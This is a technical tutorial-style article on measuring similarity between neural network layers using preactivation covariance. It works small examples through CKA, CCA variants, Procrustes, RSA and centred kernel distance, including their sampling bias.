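# Comparing the hidden layers of neural networks through the covariance of their preactivations

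## What is a preactivation, and what does its covariance record?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten categories. It does this in stages called layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer. This sum is the neuron's preactivation, and applying a fixed nonlinear function to it gives the neuron's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

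A layer of 500 neurons turns every input into a list of 500 preactivations. In a plain feedforward network, where each layer feeds only the next, the later layers get all their information about the input from that list. Two photographs with almost the same list will therefore produce almost the same output. The covariance of the preactivations is a table that records how similar the lists are for every pair of inputs.

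Comparing the tables of successive layers shows at which layer a network regroups its inputs, for instance where photographs of dogs in different light begin to produce similar lists. Comparing the tables of two networks tests whether separate training runs ended in the same grouping, since equal accuracy alone doesn't show this. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks of one design learn similar representations from different random starting weights, whether the layers of different designs correspond, and how similar the representations are when the training data differ. Neuroscientists had already asked such questions about brain areas, individuals and species, and Kornblith's group was inspired by their methods.

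### One small network

Take a network with two input numbers, one hidden layer of four neurons and a single output. "Hidden" means that the layer lies between input and output. The network is fully connected: every neuron receives every number from the stage below. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, N, so N = 4. The preactivation of neuron i on the input x = (x₁, x₂) is

zᵢ(x) = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂,

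where the W's are the weights. Many networks add a constant to each neuron, the bias, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) counts it as part of the preactivation. The small network has none.

The nonlinearity, φ, then gives the activation φ(zᵢ(x)). A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, however many layers it has. The last set of weights, the readout, combines the activations of the final hidden layer into the output.

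With the weights in the second column, three inputs a, b and c produce these preactivations:

| Neuron | Weights | a = (2, 1) | b = (1, 2) | c = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

ReLU alters a single entry, turning the −1 of neuron 4 on input b into 0.

In a deeper network each further layer takes the activations below it as its inputs. Theorists usually divide the sum by the square root of the width, as van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, do:

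zᵢ(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)),

with zᵢ in the upper layer and the zⱼ in the layer below. A sum of N independent random terms grows like √N, so the division keeps preactivations at the same typical size in narrow and wide layers.

### The preactivation kernel H

The three right-hand columns of the table form a matrix Z, with N rows for the neurons and P columns for the inputs. (Many papers lay it out the other way round, with inputs as rows, and their XXᵀ is then the ZᵀZ used below.) The preactivation kernel is

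H = ZᵀZ/N.

The covariance of a layer's preactivations is a matrix with P rows and P columns, one for each input. Its entry for two inputs is the product of their preactivations, averaged over the layer's neurons. The activation kernel Φ is computed the same way from activations. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines both matrices.

In the small network, the entry of H for a with itself is (4 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.75, and the entry for b with itself is also 3.75. The entry for a with b is (2 + 2 + 9 − 1)/4 = 3. Every entry that involves c is zero.

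These numbers determine all the distances between inputs inside the layer. The squared distance between two columns of Z, divided by N, equals the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice their off-diagonal entry. For a and b that is 3.75 + 3.75 − 6 = 1.5, while c lies at 3.75 from each of them. The corresponding squared distances between the original inputs are 2 and 5, so the layer's weighted sums have scaled them all by the same factor, 0.75. The nonlinearity changes their proportions. In Φ, the squared distance from a to b drops to 0.75, while the distance from c to a stays at 3.75 and the distance from c to b drops to 3.5. Comparing H with Φ therefore separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the nonlinearity.

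The entries of H depend partly on each neuron's average preactivation over the inputs. For example, the score of 3 for a and b arises entirely because neurons 1 to 3 have positive averages over the three inputs. Centring removes this contribution by subtracting each neuron's average over the P inputs from its preactivations. With J = I − 11ᵀ/P (the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/P), the centred preactivations are ZJ and the centred kernel is JHJ. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives the same formula for recorded neural responses.

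The four neurons have means 1, 1, 2 and 0. After centring, the entry for a and b falls from 3 to 0. Input c, which looked inert before, now has the largest diagonal entry, 1.5, because it lies furthest from the average input. Centring moves all the columns of Z by the same amount, so the distances between them do not change. It also cancels any bias in the layer, because a bias shifts every column equally.

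One could also centre each input's preactivations by subtracting their mean over the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, distinguish this from subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs, and point out that the two generally yield different dimensionalities. Subtracting the mean over the inputs leaves the variation that the inputs cause, which is what matters when comparing how layers arrange data.

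### The neuron covariance C

The centred matrix ZJ also yields a table of neurons against neurons,

C = (ZJ)(ZJ)ᵀ/P,

the neuron covariance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron over the inputs, and its other entries show which neurons rise and fall together. (Some formulas divide by P − 1, which changes only the overall scale.) For the small network C has four rows and four columns, against three and three for H.

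Although C and the centred H differ in size, they have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector whose direction the matrix preserves, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Let A = ZJ, and suppose v is an eigenvector of AᵀA with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, so that AᵀAv = λv. Multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av). Av cannot be zero, because then λv would be zero too, so λ is also an eigenvalue of AAᵀ. The same argument with A and Aᵀ swapped shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of AAᵀ is an eigenvalue of AᵀA. Dividing these shared eigenvalues by N gives those of the centred H, and dividing them by P gives those of C, so each nonzero eigenvalue of C is N/P times the corresponding eigenvalue of the centred H.

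In the example, AᵀA has eigenvalues 9, 3 and 0. The centred H therefore has eigenvalues 2.25 and 0.75, and C has 3 and 1, which are larger by a factor of 4/3. Without centring, H has eigenvalues 6.75 and 0.75, which are not proportional to those of C. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2024) uses the same duality in networks that feed back on themselves, with moments of time in place of inputs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) likewise treats the sample-by-sample kernel and the feature-by-feature covariance as equivalent views.

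Any quantity that depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues is therefore the same for either matrix. One example is the participation ratio that Chun and colleagues study, a soft count of the directions in which a representation varies. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, here 144/90 = 1.6. One can compute it from whichever matrix is smaller. BonnerLab's *Analyzing and comparing deep neural networks* (2023) uses 50,000 training images and a first hidden layer of 512 neurons. An input-by-input kernel on all the images would have 2.5 billion entries, while the neuron-by-neuron matrix, which the tutorial's code builds batch by batch, has about 262,000.

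The eigenvectors, however, have one entry per input in H and one per neuron in C. The leading eigenvector of the centred H is proportional to (1, 1, −2), which separates input c from a and b. The corresponding eigenvector of C is proportional to (1, 1, 2, 0), which shows how strongly each neuron contributes to that separation.

### Which of the two matrices one can compare across networks

H has one row and one column for each input, so two layers that receive the same inputs in the same order give matrices of the same size, even if the layers have different widths. Corresponding entries refer to the same pair of inputs. If we duplicated every neuron in the small network, Z would have eight rows and ZᵀZ would double, but H would not change because we divide by N, which also doubles. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, normalise their kernels by the number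 of sampled neurons in the same way, for both artificial networks and brain recordings.

The order of the neurons does not affect H either. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function of the network intact, so the numbering of neurons is a matter of bookkeeping. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives this as the reason why most measures of similarity ignore the order. H ignores more than that. Let Q be any rotation or reflection of the N-dimensional space of preactivations, which means that QᵀQ = I. Then

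(QZ)ᵀ(QZ) = ZᵀQᵀQZ = ZᵀZ,

and H is the same for QZ as for Z. Permutations are special cases of such a Q. Kornblith and colleagues defend the wider indifference on the ground that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, has no preferred axes if the random starting weights have none.

Unlike permuting the neurons, rotating the preactivations can change the activation kernel, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Rotation leaves the preactivation kernel unchanged, so two layers can have equal preactivation kernels but different activation kernels. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn the preactivations 1 and −1 of two neurons into √2 and 0. After ReLU, the squared length of the activation vector is 1 without the rotation and 2 with it.

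The neuron covariance does change under Q, becoming QCQᵀ. For example, exchanging neurons 3 and 4 of the small network changes the third diagonal entry of C from 2 to 2/3 but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. One can compare the eigenvalues of C across two networks directly, but must match the neurons before comparing its individual entries or eigenvectors. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) matches them with a rotation estimated from both networks' responses to the same inputs.

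### Two meanings of "covariance"

Statisticians and theorists of wide networks average over different things when they compute the covariance of a layer. For the statistician, the network is fixed and the inputs vary. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes the procedure for a language model, which is to collect the vectors at one layer over a large body of text, subtract their mean, and compute how each dimension varies with every other. The result is a neuron covariance like C. BonnerLab's tutorial treats the mean as zero instead of subtracting it, so its matrix is an uncentred average of products. This is a loose approximation because the tutorial uses a ReLU network, whose activations are never negative.

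Theorists hold the inputs fixed and average over random weights. Suppose a first-layer neuron receives D input numbers, and its preactivation is their weighted sum divided by √D, with random weights of mean zero and variance one. Over repeated draws of the weights, the preactivation averages to zero on every input, and its values on two inputs x and x′ have covariance x·x′/D. *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning in Some CNNs* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021) states that its statistics are also taken over the network's parameters, in contrast to work that averages over inputs to a fixed trained network. Its "pre-kernel" and "post-kernel" correspond to H and Φ.

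The layer's width connects H to this second meaning. A layer of N neurons with independent random weights is equivalent to N draws of the same random neuron, so an average over the layer approaches the average over weights as N grows. After training, the neurons may no longer be independent, because they all respond to the same errors. Bauer and colleagues still derive the connection for wide networks trained by gradient descent with added noise. Their simulations of a small recurrent network agree more closely with the predicted kernel as the width increases.

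From here on, "the covariance of a layer" means H, which is an average over neurons and has one row and one column per input. "Neuron covariance" means the matrix C. Centring always subtracts means over inputs.

### Lazy and feature-learning training

Whether H changes during training depends heavily on how the network scales its readout. In a wide network, dividing the readout's weighted sum by √N leads to the lazy regime, where the kernels of the hidden layers stay almost as they were at random initialization. Dividing by N leads to the feature-learning regime, also called rich, where the kernels change substantially and come to reflect the task.

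Van Meegen and Sompolinsky explain this geometrically. Before training, the activations are unrelated to the readout weights, so the sum of their products is typically of order √N. Dividing this sum by √N gives an output of order 1, and small changes spread over many weights are enough to fit the data. Dividing by N instead gives an output close to zero. The network can then reach the targets only if the activations align with the readout weights enough to make the sum of order N, which requires the hidden layer to change.

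A continuous range lies between these cases. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) writes the readout factor as 1/(γN) and recovers the lazy limit as γ goes to zero. The effect can appear without an enormous width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three, and only the output multiplier differs between runs. The weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons when the multiplier was 0.1, but hardly moved when it was 30, even though the error fell.

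## How are two covariance matrices turned into a similarity score?

A similarity score condenses the preactivation kernels of two layers, computed on the same P inputs, into a single number. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists more than thirty measures of similarity, and the common ones often disagree about the same pair of layers. A small example shows why. On four inputs, let

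u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1).

Each list gives one neuron's preactivations on the four inputs. A neuron with pattern u₁ separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, while a neuron with pattern u₂ separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. The two patterns are uncorrelated, and both have mean zero, so centring does not change them.

Layers A and B have two neurons each, with the patterns u₁ and u₂ in A, and 3u₁ and u₂ in B. If we plot each input as a point whose coordinates are its two preactivations, the inputs sit at the corners of a square in layer A, and at the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide in layer B. Both layers make the same two distinctions between inputs, but the one along u₁ is three times as strong in B. The similarity of the two layers is 0.78, 0.89 or 1, depending on which of three widely used scores we choose.

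### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats each centred kernel as one long list of P² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Write K for the centred kernel JHJ. Then

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K(A), K(B)⟩ / (‖K(A)‖ ‖K(B)‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm).

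In the example, the first row of K(A) is (1, 0, 0, −1) and the first row of K(B) is (5, 4, −4, −5). Their dot product is 10, and their sums of squares are 2 and 82. The other three rows give the same values, so CKA = 40/√(8 × 328) = 0.78.

The word "linear" means the kernel's entries are plain inner products. One can also use a kernel that levels off as the distance between two inputs grows, such as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

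The formula is much older than its use on neural networks. According to *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013), Escoufier introduced it in 1973 as the RV coefficient, a correlation between two sets of variables. In machine learning, *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001) proposed the cosine between uncentred kernels, mainly to measure how well a kernel suits a set of labels. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) added the centring. Kornblith's group applied the centred version to hidden layers in 2019.

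Centring matters because a neuron's average level can affect the score more than its pattern does. If one layer has the single neuron u₁ + 3 and another has the single neuron u₂ + 3, where u₁ and u₂ are unrelated, the cosine between the uncentred kernels is 0.81. Centring reduces it to 0. Cortes and colleagues met this problem in practice when they scored a range of kernels against the labels of five datasets and checked whether kernels with higher scores also predicted better. On one dataset, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.45 without centring and 0.95 with it. The difference was much smaller on the other four.

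### The same score from pairs of neurons

One can also compute linear CKA without building any input-by-input matrix. Let X = Z(A)J and Y = Z(B)J be the centred preactivations of the two layers, with neurons as rows, and define the neuron cross-covariance

C(A, B) = XYᵀ/P.

It has one row for each neuron of A and one column for each neuron of B, and each entry is the covariance of one such pair over the inputs. The trace of a matrix, tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it stays the same when the factors of a product rotate in order. Therefore

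tr(XᵀX YᵀY) = tr(YXᵀ XYᵀ) = ‖XYᵀ‖².

Apart from constants, the left side is the numerator of CKA and the right side is the sum of all squared covariances between a neuron of A and a neuron of B. The same step turns each factor of the denominator into the norm of a neuron covariance. The constants cancel, which leaves

CKA(A, B) = ‖C(A, B)‖² / (‖C(A)‖ ‖C(B)‖).

In the example, C(A, B) is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, C(A) is the identity and C(B) is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The score is again (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82) = 0.78. In this form, the numerator is a sum of squares, so CKA is never negative. It can't exceed 1 because it is a cosine.

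The numerator depends on the cross-covariance, which can't be computed from the two neuron covariances C(A) and C(B). If one layer has only the neuron u₁ and another has only the neuron u₂, both neuron covariances are the single number 1, and CKA is 0. If we compare the first layer with a copy of itself, both neuron covariances are still 1, but CKA is 1. A neuron covariance is an average over the inputs, so it doesn't show which input produced which response. Comparing two networks with CKA therefore requires running both on the same inputs and keeping their responses paired.

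### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) asks how well weighted sums of one layer's neurons can match weighted sums of the other's. It chooses a set of weights for each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The procedure then repeats, using only sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, until the narrower layer runs out of directions. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive all the correlations at once, as the singular values of

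C(A)^(−1/2) C(A, B) C(B)^(−1/2).

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, they are the diagonal entries. Multiplying by C(A)^(−1/2) and C(B)^(−1/2) rescales each layer so that every direction has variance 1. In the example, this divides the 3 in C(A, B) by 3 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Both canonical correlations are 1, so their mean, the usual summary score, is also 1.

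CCA would give the same result for any other stretching of layer B. If M is an invertible matrix, the neurons of MZ(B) can form the same weighted sums as the neurons of Z(B), so no canonical correlation changes.

The rescaling also gives more weight to low-variance directions, which may be little more than noise. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which first keeps only the strongest principal directions of each layer, enough to account for 99% of its variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the two sets of directions. Layer B's weaker direction holds 10% of that layer's variance, so SVCCA keeps it and the score stays at 1.

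The cut-off can have abrupt effects. If one layer has the neurons 9u₁ and u₂, and another has u₁ and 9u₂, the weaker direction in each layer holds 1.2% of the variance. The cut-off keeps both directions in each layer, so SVCCA is 1. If each 9 becomes a 10, the weaker directions hold just under 1% and the cut-off removes them. This leaves only u₁ in one layer and u₂ in the other, so SVCCA falls to 0. Linear CKA changes little, from 0.025 to 0.020.

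Projection-weighted CCA replaces the cut-off with a weighted average. Morcos and colleagues had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took these unstable directions for noise and concluded that a plain mean underestimates similarity. Their score is

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,

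where hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern in the first layer, scaled to length 1, zⱼ is the pattern of that layer's j-th neuron, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A direction counts for more when the layer's neurons express it more. In a synthetic test with a shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell as the share of noise directions grew, while the weighted mean stayed almost level and SVCCA came in between.

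Every canonical correlation between A and B is 1, so no weighting can change their average. The weights do matter for B and a layer D with neurons u₁ and u₃, where u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1) is uncorrelated with u₁ and u₂. The canonical correlations between B and D are 1 (for the shared u₁) and 0, and their plain mean is 0.5. Projection-weighted CCA is asymmetric because its score depends on which layer the weights come from. The weights from B are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a score of 0.75, while those from D are equal and give 0.5.

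### The Procrustes score

The Procrustes score has a simple geometric meaning. Centre both clouds of points, scale them to the same overall size, rotate or reflect one until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure the gap that remains. The squared gap equals the sizes of the two clouds minus twice their overlap, and the largest overlap that any rotation can achieve is the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, write the resulting cosine as

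(sum of the singular values of C(A, B)) / √(tr C(A) × tr C(B)).

In the example, this is (3 + 1)/√(2 × 10) = 0.89. No rotation would increase it, because the sides of the square and the rectangle already line up.

The formula also works for layers of unequal width, where it is equivalent to adding neurons that are always silent to the narrower layer. Harvey and colleagues prove that the two centred kernels alone are enough to compute the same cosine. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out that the unscaled version, the Procrustes distance, grows with the overall size of the preactivations, whereas the cosine and its angle do not.

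CKA and the Procrustes cosine both equal 1 exactly when one centred kernel is a multiple of the other. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, prove that if two sets of vectors have the same kernel, a distance-preserving linear map carries one set onto the other. A score of 1 therefore means that the two sets have the same shape, up to position, orientation and size. Below 1, the two scores can differ widely, and Harvey's group, which examined the relation analytically and numerically, does not expect them to be interchangeable in practice.

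For sorting many networks into groups, the angle is safer than one minus the cosine. A distance should obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two layers should never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose one layer has only u₁, layer A has both patterns, and another layer has only u₂. The CKA of A with each of the others is 0.71, and the CKA between the other two is 0. One minus CKA puts A at a distance of 0.29 from each of them but puts them 1 apart, which violates the inequality. The angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy it. The Procrustes cosine gives the same numbers. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) found such violations in real data when it used one minus an averaged correlation. They affected 17 of 1,128 pairs in a set of brain recordings and about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs in a large collection of image networks.

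### Why the scores disagree

Layers A and B contain the same patterns, so the scores can differ only in how much weight they give to the strength of each pattern. The strengths are (1, 1) in A and (3, 1) in B. The Procrustes score is the cosine between these two lists. CKA is the cosine between the lists of squares, (1, 1) and (9, 1). CCA first sets every strength to 1 and compares (1, 1) with (1, 1). Stretching u₁ in layer B by other factors gives:

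| Strength of u₁ in B | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.774 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.714 | 1 |

Neither CKA nor the Procrustes cosine falls below 0.707, because u₁ always makes up half of layer A's variance.

Kornblith and colleagues derive the general rule for layers whose patterns match only in part. Let vᵢ(A) be the eigenvectors of A's centred kernel, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ(A) the eigenvalues. The sum of the squared canonical correlations is

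Σᵢⱼ ⟨vᵢ(A), vⱼ(B)⟩²,

which runs over the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. The numerator of CKA is the same sum with each term multiplied by λᵢ(A)λⱼ(B), the variances along the two directions. A very strong shared direction can therefore hide any disagreement elsewhere. If one layer has the neurons 10u₁ and u₂ and another has 10u₁ and u₃, their weaker patterns are entirely unrelated, but CKA is 0.9999. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

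Which behaviour is better depends on whether strength carries information. Raghu's group wanted a score that stays the same under any invertible linear map, because a layer's output usually goes through another linear map before the network uses it. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. This argument fails for preactivations, because they pass through the nonlinearity before any later weights could undo the change.

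Kornblith's group gave three arguments against this invariance, the first of which is a theorem. If two layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and their response matrices have the highest possible rank, then some invertible matrix turns the responses of one layer into those of the other. A score that ignores all invertible maps must therefore give both layers the same similarity to any third layer, whatever they have learned. When the responses are centred, the required number of neurons falls by one. On the four inputs of the example, any two layers with three linearly independent centred patterns have a mean canonical correlation of 1, even if one of the layers consists of random numbers. This matters in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples.

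Their second reason was that training is sensitive to such maps. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what the model learns first, though rotating them need not.

Finally, Kornblith's group found that networks trained from different random starts developed similar large principal components. These components largely determine the distances between inputs, but a score that ignores their size cannot distinguish two networks that share their large components from two that share only small ones. The group concluded that a score should ignore only rotations, reflections and overall scale. In their convolutional networks, linear CKA matched corresponding layers far more reliably than CCA did.

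The theorem rules out plain CCA for wide layers with few inputs. The other two arguments are less conclusive because they show that strength matters, but not that the right weight is the variance, as in CKA, rather than its square root, as in the Procrustes score when patterns match. Kornblith's group left open whether other weightings would work better.

### Comparing distances instead of inner products

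Neuroscientists usually start from the distances between responses. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers record the response pattern that each stimulus evokes, tabulate the distance between every pair of patterns, and compare this table with one from another brain region, person or model (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

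RSA is a family of methods that can disagree with each other as much as CKA and CCA do. For example, layers A and B can be compared using the squared distances between all six pairs of inputs in each layer. The cosine similarity between the two sets of distances is 0.91, the Pearson correlation is 0.59, and the Spearman rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.87. Any RSA value should therefore be reported with the exact method used to compute it.

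*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA gives exactly the same score as linear CKA if it uses squared distances, centres the distance tables and compares them with the cosine. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The first term is constant along each row of the table and the second is constant down each column, so centring the table by multiplying by J on both sides removes both and leaves −2K. The factor −2 cancels in the cosine, so RSA computed this way gives 0.78, the same as CKA.

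Without centring, the cosine between two distance tables is inflated, because distances are never negative and so any two tables overlap. If one layer has only u₁ and another has only u₂, their uncentred cosine is 0.5, even though the patterns have nothing in common. Williams gives a similar case with three inputs in two dimensions, where the uncentred score is at least 1/3 however the points are arranged.

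The centred kernel distance (CKD) uses the same centred kernels as CKA but subtracts them instead of taking an angle. In the definition of Xiong and colleagues, its value for a given set of inputs is

CKD(A, B) = ‖K(A) − K(B)‖ / P,

which is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between corresponding entries. For layers A and B every entry differs by exactly 4, so CKD = 4. Identical kernels give 0, and there is no upper limit. Doubling all the preactivations of layer A gives a layer whose CKA with the original is 1 but whose CKD from it is 2.1. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, and its square, unlike CKA, has an estimator without sampling bias.

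All these scores stay the same when one adds a constant to a neuron's preactivations. They differ in what else leaves them unchanged:

| Score | A against B | Rotation or reflection | Overall rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.89 | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
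| SVCCA | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same directions survive the cut |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1 | can change | unchanged | can change |
| RSA (cosine, uncentred squared distances) | 0.91 | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| CKD | 4 | unchanged | changes | changes |

Projection-weighted CCA is sensitive to rotation because its weights add up absolute values neuron by neuron.

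### Similarity as agreement between linear readouts

So far the scores describe shapes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected them to what one can extract from a layer. Suppose we want a weighted sum of a layer's preactivations to reproduce a target t, a list of P desired values, one for each input. With X again standing for the centred preactivations, choose the weights w that maximise

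(1/P) tᵀXᵀw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term increases as the readout agrees more closely with the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix G. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = G⁻¹Xt/P, so the readout's values on the inputs are Rt, where R = XᵀG⁻¹X/P.

Two layers with the same target produce the readouts R(A)t and R(B)t, and the inner product of these readouts measures how much they agree. Its average over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs is tr(R(A)R(B)). If G is the identity, the penalty applies to the size of the weights and R is proportional to the centred kernel. Normalizing by the corresponding averages for each layer with itself then gives linear CKA. If G is the neuron covariance, the penalty applies to the variance of the readout instead, and the same normalization gives the mean squared canonical correlation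 for layers of equal width with invertible neuron covariances.

In the example, suppose the target is u₁ + u₂ = (2, 0, 0, −2). With a penalty on the weights, layer A's readout is the target itself. Layer B's readout is 9u₁ + u₂ = (10, 8, −8, −10), because a small weight on its strong neuron has a large effect. The cosine between the two readouts is 0.78. With a penalty on the readout's variance instead, both readouts equal the target. CKA thus measures how well the layers' readouts agree when large weights are penalized, while CCA measures how well they agree when only the readout's variance is penalized.

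The centred kernel distance fits the same scheme because its square is, up to a constant, the average squared difference between the two readouts when the penalty falls on the weights. The Procrustes distance is less tightly related to readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between suitably scaled layers is small, the average difference between their readouts is also small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the kernels is concentrated in a few directions, that is, has a low participation ratio. When this difference is spread over many directions, two layers can have quite different shapes and still support similar readouts on average.

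This kind of agreement concerns the information that a linear readout can recover. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that these scores were not designed to show that two systems work by the same mechanism. The score also depends on the choice of targets. Uncorrelated targets amount to arbitrary labellings of the inputs, and most of these correspond to no sensible task. In a real task, similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Harvey's group shows how to weight the average towards chosen targets, which can change how similar two layers appear. For example, if the only task of interest were to separate inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4, the target would be u₂, and layers A and B would give identical readouts.

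## How many inputs and neurons does a comparison need?

The examples so far treated four inputs as the only ones. In practice the inputs are a sample, such as a thousand photographs, and the score on the sample estimates the score on all photographs. If the sample is too small, linear CKA can be high even for layers that have nothing in common.

### The score of two unrelated layers

Suppose layers A and B have N neurons each, and every preactivation on every input is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. No neuron of A is correlated with any neuron of B, so over all possible inputs the CKA is 0.

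Now take P inputs. A diagonal entry of H is the average of N squared draws, which is close to 1. An off-diagonal entry is the average of N products of independent draws, which has mean 0 and a typical size of 1/√N. The numerator of CKA adds up the products of corresponding entries in the two kernels. The P diagonal products contribute about 1 each, and the others cancel on average, so the numerator is about P. The squared norm of each kernel is about P from the diagonal plus P²/N from the off-diagonal entries. Therefore

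CKA ≈ P / (P + P²/N) = N/(N + P).

Centring changes the entries slightly, but the formula also holds for centred kernels. When N = P, the score of two unrelated layers is 0.5. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, it is 0.91. Reducing it to 0.05 requires 19 inputs per neuron, or 19,000 inputs for layers of 1,000 neurons.

For layers of different widths the formula becomes 1/√((1 + P/N_A)(1 + P/N_B)), so a wider layer scores higher simply because it is wider. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random layer of 1,024 neurons with random layers of 10 to 250,000 neurons, using 1,024 inputs. The uncorrected score rose with the width of the second layer. According to the formula, it should rise from 0.07 to 0.71.

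Layers with some true similarity also score too high. Suppose each neuron of A correlates equally with one partner in B, and the true CKA is c. The same calculation gives a sample score of (N + cP)/(N + P), a weighted average of 1 and c. If c = 0.25 and N = P, the sample score is 0.625. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the score in this set-up approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity.

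Neurons in real layers are correlated, which reduces the number of inputs a comparison needs. For two unrelated layers with correlated neurons, the participation ratio γ replaces N, and the score is about γ/(γ + P). Two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons with a participation ratio of 20 would score 0.02 on 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.5 if their neurons were uncorrelated. But γ has to be estimated from the same inputs, and the estimate can't exceed P − 1, so a small sample can make a layer look simpler than it is.

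Other scores behave differently. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that projection-weighted CCA approached its ceiling once the layers had about as many neurons as there were inputs, while SVCCA hardly changed with width. RSA with a rank correlation between distances stayed near zero. It leaves out the comparisons of each input with itself, which inflate CKA.

### Pairing an input or a neuron with itself

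The numerator of CKA sums over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. In the example above, the whole numerator comes from these P self-pairs. The true value does not include them, because it is an average over pairs of independently drawn inputs.

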